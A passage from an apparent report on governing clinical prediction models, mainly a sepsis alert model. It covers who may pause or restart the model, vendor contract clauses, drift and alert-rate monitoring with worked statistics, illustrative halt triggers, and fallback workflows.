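A more serious objection to letting one person pause the model is that colleagues may press that person to turn it back on. A junior physician who pauses it may get a call from the head of intensive care, who wants the alerts back. Written triggers help because the physician can point to a rule that required the pause instead of defending a hunch. The policy can also bar anyone, however senior, from reversing a pause alone, and protect staff who pause the model in good faith. That protection will sometimes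 cover poor judgment, so the hospital should look for patterns across pauses and retrain staff who need it.

A group that must approve a restart can keep a useful model off indefinitely by never deciding. The policy should name an executive who must convene the group if the review date passes without a decision. The model should stay off until the group decides, since an automatic restart would let people restore it by missing a meeting.

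The asymmetric rule is a good default for a warning system when staff have another way to find sick patients. It is harder to defend where care has come to depend on the model, as it had at the hospitals in the 2026 comparison of Epic's two versions. There, asking the on-call person to get a second opinion by telephone takes a few minutes and is probably worth it.

### What laboratories and Virginia Mason can teach

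Hospital laboratories must already withhold patients' results when a quality check fails, even if no one has proved harm. Under 42 CFR part 493, the US regulation for clinical laboratories, staff test control samples with known expected values, and the control results must meet the laboratory's criteria before it reports patients' results. If the controls fail, the laboratory must correct the problem, document what it did, and check whether the fault affected patient results obtained since the last acceptable run.

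A laboratory technologist can withhold test results without a committee's approval. The laboratory sets the criteria beforehand, and a failed control is enough to stop reporting, even if a busy emergency department is waiting for a potassium level. Supervisors must ensure that the laboratory reports no results until the test system is working properly. This is a strong precedent for written criteria for switching off a model, and for requiring more evidence to restart it than to stop it.

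A predictive model has no complete equivalent of a laboratory's control sample. A hospital could run the same invented patients through the software each morning and check that their scores hadn't changed, which would catch a faulty update. This check would not detect a change in the relationship between fever and sepsis, because the software would still give the invented patients their old scores. Detecting that change requires outcomes from real patients, which take days or weeks to collect. Staff are also less likely to notice a missing sepsis alert than a missing laboratory result, because a physician who orders a test expects a result, but no one on a ward is waiting for an alert.

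Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle set a precedent for the broader right to stop. In 2002 it adapted Toyota's practice of letting any worker stop the production line. Under its patient safety alert system, any staff member who sees a situation likely to harm a patient must report it at once and stop any activity that could cause further harm. Leaders then investigate.

The comparison with nurses and Toyota workers gives only limited support for letting any clinician switch off a model. A nurse who stops an unsafe injection acts on what she can see, and the other wards carry on. If she switches off a sepsis model, patients she has never seen lose its warnings. Toyota workers also have less power to stop the line than is often assumed. A worker who pulls the cord summons a team leader, and the line stops only if they cannot fix the problem before the car leaves that station.

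For a predictive model, pulling the cord is most like requesting a halt. Anyone may do it, someone must come quickly, and that person can order the halt. Hospitals should copy the guaranteed response most of all, because a right to raise concerns does little good if the concerns sit unread until Monday.

### What current guidance assigns

Joyce and colleagues give the most detailed recent guidance on roles, drawing on a September 2025 workshop with staff from health systems, technology companies and federal agencies. They found that clear accountability for individual AI tools is "often lacking in practice". As a first step, they recommend a deployment team for each tool, including a business owner who knows the clinical workflow and a technology owner who knows the software. A hospital that buys a model still needs its own technology owner, and some health systems appoint someone from the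 IT staff.

A separate governance team oversees the deployment and, if possible, shares no members with the deployment team. This separation deals with the conflict of interest of the model's champion better than any declaration of interests. It will be hard to achieve in a hospital where the same two people understand every model. The hospital must also identify who reviews monitoring results, who manages new versions and who is accountable for final safety decisions.

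The white paper allows the final decision-maker to come from the deployment team, the governance team or the senior members of the governance body. Joyce and colleagues want a substitute workflow and plans for pausing or disabling a tool in place before it goes live, but they do not specify who may act overnight.

In the Duke Health example, staff reporting a safety incident can mark the report as involving AI. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team then join the hospital's usual review, along with the model's clinical owner and model owner. The two owners carry out the remedy, and serious events go up to governance leaders "in a timely fashion". A hospital copying this scheme should replace that phrase with a time limit in minutes or hours.

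An earlier paper from the same institute, Duke-Margolis (2024), notes that a governance committee may only make recommendations about buying and implementing a tool, while senior executives or individual business owners make the final decision. If the same arrangement applies to halts, a committee that votes to stop a model still needs the responsible executive or owner to agree.

Guidance for public hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria comes closer to naming the decision-maker. *Governance Models for AI Solutions in Victorian Public Health Services* (Victorian Department of Health, May 2026) assigns decisions to continue, scale, modify or discontinue a tool to the health service, through its governance arrangements and the approved executive or clinical owner. Under the guidance, a proposed tool should not proceed until it has such an owner. But the passage on discontinuing concerns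 tools that fail to deliver their expected benefits, which a committee can take time to discuss. The guidance does not give anyone the power to order an urgent halt.

A companion document, *Roles, Responsibilities and Escalation Pathways for AI in Victorian Public Health Services*, sets out whom to notify about incidents. Health services must inform the department of a significant IT incident within an hour, and of any cybersecurity incident as soon as they detect or suspect it. They must report the most serious patient safety events to the state's safety agency, but need not report events without serious harm. A model that runs normally but produces misleading scores does not fit neatly into any of these categories, so the hospital has to handle it through its own procedures. The document does not specify who may switch the model off.

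In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) argues that each tool needs a named clinical owner and an oversight body, and that governance works only when someone has "both the information and authority to act". He would let hospitals vary their committees but would require all of them to assign the authority to restrict or stop use. This is one surgeon's proposal, and he did not test it in a hospital. His criterion is still useful because in many hospitals the authority to act on what an analyst sees on the dashboard belongs to a chief medical officer who never opens it.

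### Deputies, turnover and small hospitals

Authority to halt the model should belong to a post rather than a named person. If the policy names Dr. Lee, nobody has that authority when she is on vacation or after she takes another job. The on-call rota should show who holds the authority at any hour. Each post also needs a deputy who can act without first proving that the holder is unreachable, and fifteen minutes without an answer is a reasonable time to wait.

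Joyce and colleagues recommend reassigning accountability whenever people change roles or leave, and keeping a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool that shows who is accountable for each. The hospital's personnel department can check the inventory before anyone's last day to see which tools need a new accountable person. If a post still falls vacant, its powers should pass automatically to someone else, such as the chair of the governance committee.

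Small hospitals cannot staff all this alone. Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. These hospitals could share an on-call rota. If ten hospitals each supply one person, they can cover every night with each person on duty one night in ten.

Victoria's Department of Health allows small and rural services to share governance through regional networks or partnerships with larger hospitals. Each service must still approve its own spending, assess its own privacy and cybersecurity risks, and approve clinical use through its local process. Halting a model is not among these listed duties, but a service that must approve clinical use should also be able to withdraw that approval locally.

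London has a looser arrangement. Under *A Framework for the safe, efficient and effective implementation, use and maintenance* of AI in the city's health services, each regional care system has an AI Lead, usually a group or organization, that offers expertise and tracks projects. One organization may do most of a product's monitoring for all its users, but each provider still governs its own use. The advisory group that brings providers together is expressly not a governance forum.

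The lead organization can therefore discover a fault on Friday afternoon and warn ten hospitals without being able to stop the model at any of them. Local control causes some delay, but it is useful because a fault at one hospital may not exist at another. A sensible compromise is to let the shared on-call person pause the model anywhere in the network and let each hospital decide when to resume. This requires every hospital to give the network a telephone number that someone answers at night.

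### Models the hospital cannot switch off

Michigan was able to pause alerts from a model it had bought because they appeared in its own record system. Other products run on the vendor's servers. The London framework describes this as the usual way to buy AI, and notes that it may limit what a hospital can change and how it can monitor the product. Before signing a contract, a hospital should find out whether its own staff can hide the output. If they can, they do not need the vendor's help to protect patients, even if the vendor's servers keep calculating scores.

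The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US health organizations that advises the government, covers bought models in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The guide recommends suspending a system during an incident when the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it running, but its chart of responsibilities does not list that decision. The closest entry covers rolling back a model and recovering the system. The IT team and vendor do this work, the chief information officer and the business owner are jointly accountable for it, and clinical leaders only give advice.

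That division makes sense for a cyberattack, and the guide comes from the council's cybersecurity group. It suits a drifting sepsis model less well, because the main question is whether patients are safer with the alerts or without them. When two people are jointly accountable, each may also wait for the other to act. A hospital that uses the chart should add a line for suspension and assign it to one clinician's post.

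The guide's sample contract language gives a hospital useful rights, mostly tied to a particular event:

- Before a planned update, the vendor gives 30 days' notice. The hospital tests the update first and may delay or reject one that fails its criteria.
- If an update makes the system unstable or less accurate, the vendor must help restore the previous version.
- The vendor reports critical incidents, including model failures, within 2 hours and others within 24. It helps contain them at no additional charge.
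- If performance falls by more than an agreed amount, the vendor tells the hospital within a suggested 48 hours. It also revalidates the model after reports of poor clinical performance, and at least once a year, and gives the hospital a report of the results.
- After a serious incident, the vendor must explain the cause and show that it has fixed the problem. The hospital may keep the system isolated until it is satisfied.

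The last of these is an asymmetric rule in contract form. But none of the clauses lets the hospital have the vendor suspend the model on demand. Suppose the hospital merges with a cancer center and the model's false alerts double. The cause is the change in patients, so there is no update to reject, and the previous version would probably do no better. The drift clause entitles the hospital to a notice and a new validation, but it does not require the vendor to stop the alerts in the meantime. The hospital could end the contract, but the sample terms suggest 90 days' notice for doing so without cause.

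A hospital should therefore add a suspension clause to its contract with the vendor. The clause should require the vendor to stop all output to the hospital's staff within an hour of a call from an authorized post, at any time of day, without asking for proof of a fault. It should also require the vendor to keep the scores and logs, and not to resume service until the hospital agrees in writing.

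The clause should also exclude requested suspensions from the vendor's uptime guarantee. Under the sample language, the vendor guarantees 99.9% uptime each month, with an exception only for scheduled maintenance. That allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so a vendor that suspends the model for longer at the hospital's request could owe the hospital a credit. Removing this penalty costs the hospital nothing and gives the vendor one less reason to object when the hospital calls to request a suspension.

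### A sample delegation for a sepsis model

In the example below, anyone may request a halt, one on-call person decides whether to order it, and a group approves restarts. The posts and times are examples for a mid-sized hospital to adapt, and no regulator or professional body has endorsed them.

**ILLUSTRATIVE: Authority to halt the sepsis model, adult inpatient wards**

| Power or duty | Holder | Terms |
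|---|---|---|
| Ignore an alert for one patient | Treating nurse or physician | Needs no permission. |
| Request a halt | Any member of staff | Calls the on-call informatics physician through the switchboard and gets an answer within 30 minutes. |
| Order a pause | On-call informatics physician. Deputy: on-call medical administrator, after 15 minutes without an answer | May pause the model on one ward or throughout the hospital. Must pause or review it when a written trigger requires. Sets a review within 24 hours. |
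| Pause automatically | Software rule | Applies only when laboratory results or vital signs stop reaching the model. Pages the on-call informatics physician and the nursing supervisor. |
| Carry out the pause | On-call record-system analyst. Deputy: IT duty manager | Hides alerts and scores within 30 minutes and confirms this by telephone. Keeps the model in silent mode, still computing and storing scores, unless the order specifies otherwise. |
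| Tell the wards | Nursing supervisor | Announces the pause as it takes effect and starts the fallback. |
| Inform the vendor | Technical owner | Does so by the next working day, or immediately if the vendor must act. The vendor may not resume output without written approval. |
| Approve a restart | Clinical owner, technical owner and one governance committee member with no role in the model | All three must agree. No one may reverse a pause alone. |
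| Resolve a missed review | Chief medical officer | Convenes the restart group within 24 hours. The model stays off until the group decides. |
| Retire the model | AI governance committee | Decides after hearing from both owners and from ward nurses. |
| Fill a vacant post | Chair of the governance committee | Holds a vacant owner's powers and appoints a successor within 14 days. |
| Test the arrangement | Technical owner | Makes an unannounced test call every three months, at night, and records how long it takes to reach someone who can carry out a pause. |

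## Setting the conditions that trigger a halt

Under the sample delegation, the on-call physician must pause or review the sepsis model when a written trigger requires it. To write these triggers, a hospital needs a record of the conditions in which the model was acceptable and measurements that show when those conditions no longer hold. The fastest measurements are the least conclusive. A hospital can learn within an hour that laboratory results have stopped reaching the model, but may need months to learn that the predictions have become less accurate.

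Hospitals often have to devise their own triggers for halting a model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. *AI Monitoring*, an article from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, reports that most organizations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It recommends, at a minimum, a fixed schedule, named metrics, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep using a tool.

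### A written list of validated conditions

"Adult inpatients" is too vague to act on. If nobody tested the model on transplant patients, the list should mark them as untested. The table shows what such a list needs, with invented entries for a sepsis model.

| Condition | Example entry | Change that calls for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Adults, excluding obstetric, hospice and transplant patients | The hospital opens a cancer service |
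| Units | Named medical and surgical wards | A ward starts taking intensive care patients |
| Devices | Named laboratory analyzers, thermometers and bedside monitors | The laboratory replaces an analyzer |
| Data feeds | Source, unit, normal delay and usual share of missing values for each input | A charting update moves or renames a field |
| Software | Model version, alert threshold and record-system version | The vendor issues an update |
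| Outcome definition | Diagnostic criteria for sepsis and the hours ahead that the model predicts | Coding staff adopt new criteria |

The alert threshold belongs on the list because lowering it from 6 to 5 changes which patients get an alert, even though the software is the same. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the model version for each clinical release and keeping a record of the data behind it. If someone changes a threshold, retrains the model or alters how a laboratory field feeds into it, the hospital should reassess the model's claimed performance.

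The list also needs baseline numbers, such as the usual alert rate and the share of patients with a fever, ideally from the hospital's own validation. A hospital that never validated the model can use figures from its first two stable months, but those figures show what was normal there, which may not have been acceptable.

### Broken or missing inputs

The fastest trigger is a fault in the data feed. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* treats such faults, including unexpected variables and incompatible data types, as needing immediate attention, and separates them from drift that builds up slowly.

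These faults can be hard to notice on the ward because many models replace a missing value with a typical one. If the laboratory connection fails, the software may score a septic patient as though the white cell count were normal, so the nurse sees fewer alerts and no error message.

The technical owner can set up automatic checks on how many results arrive, how many patients lack a value, and whether the values are possible. A temperature of 101.7 in a field for degrees Celsius probably means a device has switched to Fahrenheit. The checks should cover each source separately, because most results will still arrive if one of four analyzers loses its connection.

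These checks take minutes to hours, and most of their false alarms come from quiet periods. Suppose a ward normally receives three results an hour, arriving independently. It will receive none in about 5% of hours, so an hourly check would raise roughly one false alarm a day. Checking every three hours would cut that to one in nearly three years. Real results arrive in batches, especially after the morning blood draw, so the hospital should compare each period with the same hours on earlier days.

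### Changed inputs

Data can arrive intact and still describe different patients. A common measure of this is the population stability index, which banks use to check credit-scoring models. The technical owner sorts patients into groups for each input, compares each group's share now with its share at validation, and adds up the differences:

population stability index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

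Suppose 20% of patients had a fever at validation and 45% have one now. The share without a fever has fallen from 80% to 55%, so the index is

(0.45 − 0.20) × ln(0.45 / 0.20) + (0.55 − 0.80) × ln(0.55 / 0.80) = 0.203 + 0.094 ≈ 0.30.

By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes these cut-offs to Lewis, a writer on credit scoring. They are rules of thumb for lenders and are not based on harm to patients. If the share of patients with fever rises from 20% to 35%, the index is only about 0.12, which counts as a small change, although most physicians would want to know about it.

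The cut-offs also don't change with the number of patients. If a ward sorts 50 patients a week into ten equal groups, chance alone will push the index past 0.25 in roughly one week in five. A conventional significance test, by contrast, will flag a trivial change if there is enough data. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. By the test, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance is only 0.15%, yet the stability index is 0.0001.

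If a group disappears, the index becomes infinite, so the software needs a rule for empty groups. Clinicians may prefer the overlap between the old and new distributions, which is calculated by taking the smaller of the old and new shares in each group and adding them together. In the fever example, the overlap is 20% + 55%, or 75%. Neither measure shows whether patients are sicker or a thermometer is reading half a degree high.

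A model's inputs can change without making its predictions worse. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their detector compared recent images and predictions with earlier ones and needed no confirmed diagnoses. It flagged the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, but the model's area under the curve barely changed. Stopping the model at that alarm would have removed a tool that still ranked patients about as well as before.

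The researchers also tested how much data the detector needed by adding male patients to samples of different sizes. With 4,000 images, it raised an alert once the increase reached 40%, but with 500 it never did. A large radiology department might collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one might need months. The detector caught a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

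In a Toronto study of health records, the alarms did coincide with worse predictions. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used data from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals and a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. The detector flagged changes in how often one hospital ran two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart strain) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting). For patients with respiratory disease, the model's area under the curve fell by 12 percentage points. The detector found no shift when it treated the pandemic as one long period, but it flagged April 2020 when it used 14-day windows, so a hospital that compares only whole years could miss a bad month.

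*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can detect a real change that has no effect on a model's predictions. The researchers altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast, and fed them to two public classifiers. A monitor of the classifiers' internal description of each image fired in 97% of tests, while a monitor of their outputs fired in 52%. The researchers then changed the internal description in ways that left every output the same, and the first monitor fired in all six tests. The alterations to the X-rays were artificial, and neither classifier met the study's own standard for accuracy, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the monitors would perform in a hospital. Neither limitation affects the result of the last experiment.

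A hospital should calculate the stability index for the model's scores as well as its inputs, because an input with a small weight can change greatly and barely move the scores. It still needs to check the inputs, because one change may raise the scores while another lowers them, leaving the average where it was. These checks usually take days or weeks, and they should lead to an investigation before anyone stops the model.

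### The alert rate

The alert rate needs no confirmed diagnoses, and it directly measures the work that the model creates. A control chart plots the rate over time against a limit that ordinary variation should rarely cross. If p is the usual share of patients with an alert and n is the number of patients, a limit three standard deviations above the baseline is

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The 2021 count by Wong and colleagues is detailed enough to try this out. In the week beginning 21 days before the first COVID-19 case, 9.4% of patients had an alert. The table uses that figure as the baseline, first for all 24 hospitals together and then for an imaginary hospital with 500 patients and the same alert rates.

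| Week beginning | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Alert rate | Limit, 24 hospitals | Limit, 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 10.5% | 13.3% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 10.5% | 13.3% |

The pooled data cross the limit in the week beginning on day 7, and the 500-patient hospital crosses it in the week beginning on day 14. Using all eight earlier weeks as the baseline lowers the limit to 9.0%, but the crossings fall in the same weeks. A hospital with 100 patients would have a limit of 18.2% and would not cross it until the week beginning on day 21.

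A weekly figure is complete only when the week ends, so the 500-patient hospital would detect the crossing on day 21. Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first case, so a weekly chart might have revealed the problem at most a few days before the nurses' complaints did. A daily chart would probably have shown the crossing about a week sooner, but with seven times as many chances for a false alarm.

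The limits assume that every count is independent, but the hospital counts the same patients day after day. A patient who scores 7 on Monday will probably still score high on Tuesday. If the 500-patient hospital pooled a week's data, it would have 3,500 daily counts from far fewer patients, and a limit of 10.9%. That limit is too tight because the formula treats each repeated count as new evidence. Long-stay patients can also raise the rate for two weeks in a row, so a second crossing adds less evidence than it seems to.

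Even when n is a single day's patients, the formula understates ordinary variation. Over the eight weeks before the first case, the pooled rate had a standard deviation of about 0.43 percentage points, while the formula predicts 0.28. Winter infections, which affect many patients at once, may explain some of the difference. If counts were independent, a weekly chart would cross a three-standard-deviation limit based on the formula by chance about once in 14 years. With the variation in these data, it would cross that limit slightly more than once a year. A hospital should therefore base its limit on the spread in its own past weeks.

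A crossing shows that something has changed, but not that the model is failing, because sicker patients should produce more alerts.

A control chart is poor at catching small, persistent changes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart catches them sooner by adding up the evidence from each patient. Suppose 9.4% of patients normally have an alert, and the hospital wants to know whether the odds of an alert have doubled. Each patient with an alert adds 0.60 to the total, each patient without one subtracts 0.09, and the total never goes below zero. At the usual alert rate, the total keeps falling back toward zero, but if the odds have doubled, it climbs until it crosses a limit.

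*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation at two NHS trusts that used charts of this kind to monitor two commercial chest X-ray tools. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and ran 5,000 simulations for each finding to set a false-alarm probability of about 5%. The tools' outputs were mostly stable, with few alarms. These results cover only one site, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the researchers extracted the other site's data too late. A hospital that wants to investigate an alarm should keep its data longer. Some of the researchers work for the platform's vendor. The study tested whether the monitoring was feasible and did not show that it protects patients.

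### Complaints and overrides

Staff can notice problems that no chart covers, such as an alert that arrives after the patient has gone to surgery. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists clusters of clinician overrides, IT tickets and reports of near misses among the signals to monitor. Senior clinicians and safety teams would then decide whether these signals reflect chance or a systematic fault.

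The delay can range from one shift to several weeks, depending on how easy it is to complain and whether anyone answers. Complaints are also less likely to be about missing alerts, because staff rarely notice them.

A single request to halt the model may reflect an unlucky shift, so a cluster of requests is more informative. If a hospital normally gets one request a week and the requests are independent, it will get three or more on the same day about once in six years. Requests are not independent when staff hear about a problem from each other, so the on-call physician should ask what each person saw.

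Overrides can fall because clinicians trust software too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In the study by Luis and colleagues, readers could accept or reject each tool's findings. Over three months, their agreement with the tools rose at one site and stayed stable at the other. The researchers suggest that the rise reflects automation bias. The evidence is limited because each site had only four readers, but a hospital should still investigate a sharp fall in overrides as well as a rise.

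### Accuracy once outcomes are known

A hospital can check whether the predictions are still right only by comparing them with outcomes, which take time to collect. Results for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days are incomplete until those 30 days have passed. Confirming sepsis cases may require a chart review or discharge codes, which can take weeks.

To check calibration, the clinical owner can take one score per patient at a fixed time, add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of cases. Suppose the scores predict 40 cases in a month and the hospital finds 60. If cases occur independently, the standard deviation is about √40, or 6.3, so any count above 59 is more than three standard deviations too high. A smaller hospital that expects 10 cases would need about 20 to cross the same three-standard-deviation limit.

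Positive predictive value also takes time to measure. If it falls from 13% to 7%, a hospital needs about 280 alerts with known outcomes before the drop reaches a limit three standard deviations below the baseline. A hospital that admits 50 patients a day and flags 19% of them needs a month to collect that many alerts, plus time to confirm the outcomes. Sepsis might also have become half as common, which would explain the drop, so the hospital should check sensitivity and calibration before attributing the drop to the model.

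The area under the curve is a poor trigger by itself. IHI describes a heart failure readmission model that ranked patients well enough to meet the usual standard on this measure, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted.

A German study found a similar gap. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built separate models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury for two hospitals, using records of 189,775 and 180,976 cases. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. The area under the curve did not change significantly for any model. But at the community hospital, the share of cases with a sepsis alert rose from 11.86% in 2018 to 17.17% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at about 1.7%. Even if the model had caught every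 case, at most 14% of alerts could have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021.

The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it probably came from longer patient records with more observations. The specialist heart and diabetes hospital had no such rise. Calibration shifted for some of the sepsis and delirium models but not for the kidney injury models. The researchers suspect the labels explain this difference, because they identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes and kidney injury with a diagnostic algorithm. If they are right, a change in coding could trigger a false alarm about calibration.

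The study found no significant loss of net benefit, which is true alerts minus false alerts, with each false alert weighted by how much harm it does relative to a missed case. At the community hospital's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, one true alert is worth about 36 false ones, so the 5.3 additional alerts per 100 patients would reduce net benefit by only 0.15 true alerts. A ward that is short of nurses might give them more weight. The study was retrospective, so no nurse had to answer the alerts. It also counted an alert at any time during a stay as correct if the patient had the condition, even if the condition began before the alert.

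### How treatment distorts measured accuracy

When an alert prompts treatment, the treatment can change the outcome that the hospital later uses to judge the model. Suppose 36 patients will develop sepsis unless someone intervenes, and the model flags 12 of them along with 88 other patients. Its positive predictive value is 12% and its sensitivity is 33%, much like the original Epic model's. If early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 12, the records will show 6 correct alerts out of 100 and 6 flagged cases out of 30. Positive predictive value will appear to fall to 6% and sensitivity to 20%. The hospital might then stop the model because of a drop that successful treatment caused.

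Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the hospital records sepsis whenever a patient is treated for it, and alerts lead physicians to treat 20 of the 88 flagged patients who don't have sepsis. The hospital will then count 32 of 100 alerts as correct, when only 12 were.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes how treatment makes it harder to check TREWS, a warning system that estimates the risk of septic shock if a patient gets only standard care. Once the patient gets antibiotics, no one can observe what would have happened under standard care alone. Checking only untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because clinicians tend to treat those who look sickest. The paper proposes measuring performance among patients with similar recorded characteristics, so that the result depends less on who got treatment. This works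 only if the record captures the relevant reasons for treatment.

In silent mode, clinicians never see the alerts, so the alerts cannot affect care. But *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) warns that silent alerts do not show how much good real ones would do. Real alerts would change patients' treatment and later measurements, and therefore the alerts that followed. In the simplest case, with one prediction at a fixed time, the number of correct silent alerts is only an upper limit on how many bad outcomes the model could prevent.

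A hospital can sometimes act before it has an undistorted estimate of a model's performance. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that monitoring can aim to minimize patients' exposure to a faulty model instead of estimating its average performance. For that purpose, a quick, imperfect signal may be more useful than an accurate one that arrives three months later. The hospital should record how often and how soon staff treat flagged patients, so that reviewers can tell whether a fall in measured accuracy coincided with a change in treatment.

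### Review levels and stop levels

A hospital can set two levels for each signal, so that it can act on weak signals without halting the model too often. At the review level, a named person must investigate by a deadline while the model stays on. At the stop level, the on-call physician must pause the model before investigating. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) recommend warning and stop thresholds that can lead to investigation, escalation or temporary suspension. Their article is expert opinion about pathology software, and they have not formally validated their framework.

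A stop level should reflect likely harm or an unmanageable workload, as well as the consequences of a wrong halt. At the 500-patient hospital, an alert rate of 9.4% means 47 alerts a day. If each takes a nurse 15 minutes, that is about 12 hours of work a day. At 20.5%, it is nearly 26 hours. The hospital can decide in advance how many nursing hours it can spare, which is easier than deciding how much drift is dangerous.

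**ILLUSTRATIVE: Triggers for the sepsis model at a 500-patient hospital**

| Signal | Review | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | The share of patients without a key input rises by 10 percentage points | No laboratory results or no vital signs reach the model for one hour |
| Changed inputs | Stability index of at least 0.1 for a key input or the scores, based on at least 1,000 patients | Never on this signal alone |
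| Alert rate | More than 13.3% of patients, or the limit from the hospital's own past weeks | At least 20% of patients for two days, and nurses cannot answer alerts within the required time |
| Requests for a halt | Any request | Three in a day from at least two wards, unless the on-call physician finds a harmless cause within an hour |
| Calibration | Cases differ from the expected number by more than three standard deviations | The same result at two monthly checks in a row, with no change in coding or treatment to explain it |
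| Validated conditions | Someone plans to change a listed condition | A new laboratory test or software version goes live without an assessment |

No study has tested these levels, and each hospital should adjust them to its own data and staffing. If two unrelated signals reach the review level on the same day, the on-call physician should decide whether to pause the model, because together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

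### Planned changes

Hospitals schedule many of the changes that take a model outside its validated conditions. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists new treatment guidelines and replacement laboratory hardware among the causes of failing predictions. Someone in the hospital usually knows about such changes weeks ahead but may not know that they affect a predictive model.

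Hospitals cannot rely on drift detectors to fill this gap. Two of the Toronto hospitals in the study by Subasri and colleagues switched to a high-sensitivity troponin test, but the detector found no shift. The new test may not have mattered to that model, or the detector may have missed its effect. A hospital that knows the date of the switch doesn't need a detector to identify the change.

Before a new test goes live, the laboratory can run the same samples on the old and new equipment. The technical owner can then run a copy of the model on both sets of results and count the patients who cross the alert threshold in only one set. If the difference is large, the hospital can adjust the input, revalidate the model or pause it on the day of the switch. Yousef and colleagues recommend a similar assessment after changes to scanners, staining, workflow or software, and revalidation where necessary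 before anyone reactivates the tool.

Purchasing and IT staff should have to check the list of validated conditions before they approve a change. An expiry date can also trigger a halt. If approval lapses after 12 months unless the committee renews it, someone has to look at the model even when drift has been too slow to cross any limit.

### Keeping false alarms manageable

False alarms increase with the number of tests. If a hospital tests each of a model's 30 inputs weekly, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, it should expect an average of 1.5 false alarms a week. If the tests are independent, 79% of weeks will have at least one. A hospital with 20 such models would average 30 false alarms a week, and its analysts would soon ignore them, as nurses ignore sepsis alerts that are often false.

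Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring methods should have explicit guarantees on their error rates. A hospital would therefore need to decide how many false alarms it can investigate and set its limits accordingly. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% per test would cut the 30 weekly false alarms to about one every 12 days, but it would also make real changes harder to detect. At the 500-patient hospital, raising the alert-rate limit from three standard deviations to four increases it from 13.3% to 14.6%, and the alert rate still crosses it in the week beginning on day 14. At five standard deviations, the limit is 15.9% and the alert rate crosses it a week later.

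The hospital can also test fewer inputs, since ten with large weights deserve more attention than 50 that barely affect the score. Requiring a signal to last for two checks removes many brief alarms but delays the rest. That delay is acceptable for a slow change in patients' ages, but not for a broken laboratory feed.

Before adopting any trigger, the technical owner should run it on at least a year of the hospital's past data, including known events such as a software upgrade or a bad influenza season. This will show how often the trigger would have fired and whether it would have caught the events that mattered. After launch, the hospital should record what each review finds. If 20 reviews in a row find nothing, the limit is probably too tight. The technical owner should test any trigger that has never fired by feeding it a simulated fault.

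## Preparing care to continue without the model

When the on-call physician pauses a sepsis model overnight, nurses have to start finding sick patients another way during the same shift. Duke's white paper recommends designing a substitute workflow. To do that, the hospital has to know everything the model was doing, which is usually more than sending alerts.

### Mapping what depends on the model

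When a hospital has used a score for several years, other work there probably depends on it. A charge nurse may use the score to decide who looks after the sickest patients. The rapid response team, which goes to patients who are getting worse, may sort its worklist by score. The alert may also open an order set, a group of tests and treatments that a physician can order together. The table lists these dependencies for an imaginary sepsis model.

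| What depends on the score | What happens when the score stops | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to the bedside nurse | No alert appears | A fallback, and a notice where the score used to be |
| Rapid response worklist | The list is empty or keeps the last scores | A list sorted by vital signs |
| Sepsis order set | Physicians lose the link in the alert | A link they can find by searching |
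| Staffing list | The charge nurse assigns patients using old scores | Assignment by the charge nurse's own assessment |
| Rule that hides fever reminders for low-scoring patients | The rule hides every reminder or none | An instruction to turn the rule off along with the model |
| Report on the time from alert to antibiotics | Patients without an alert drop out of the report | Another starting point for the clock |

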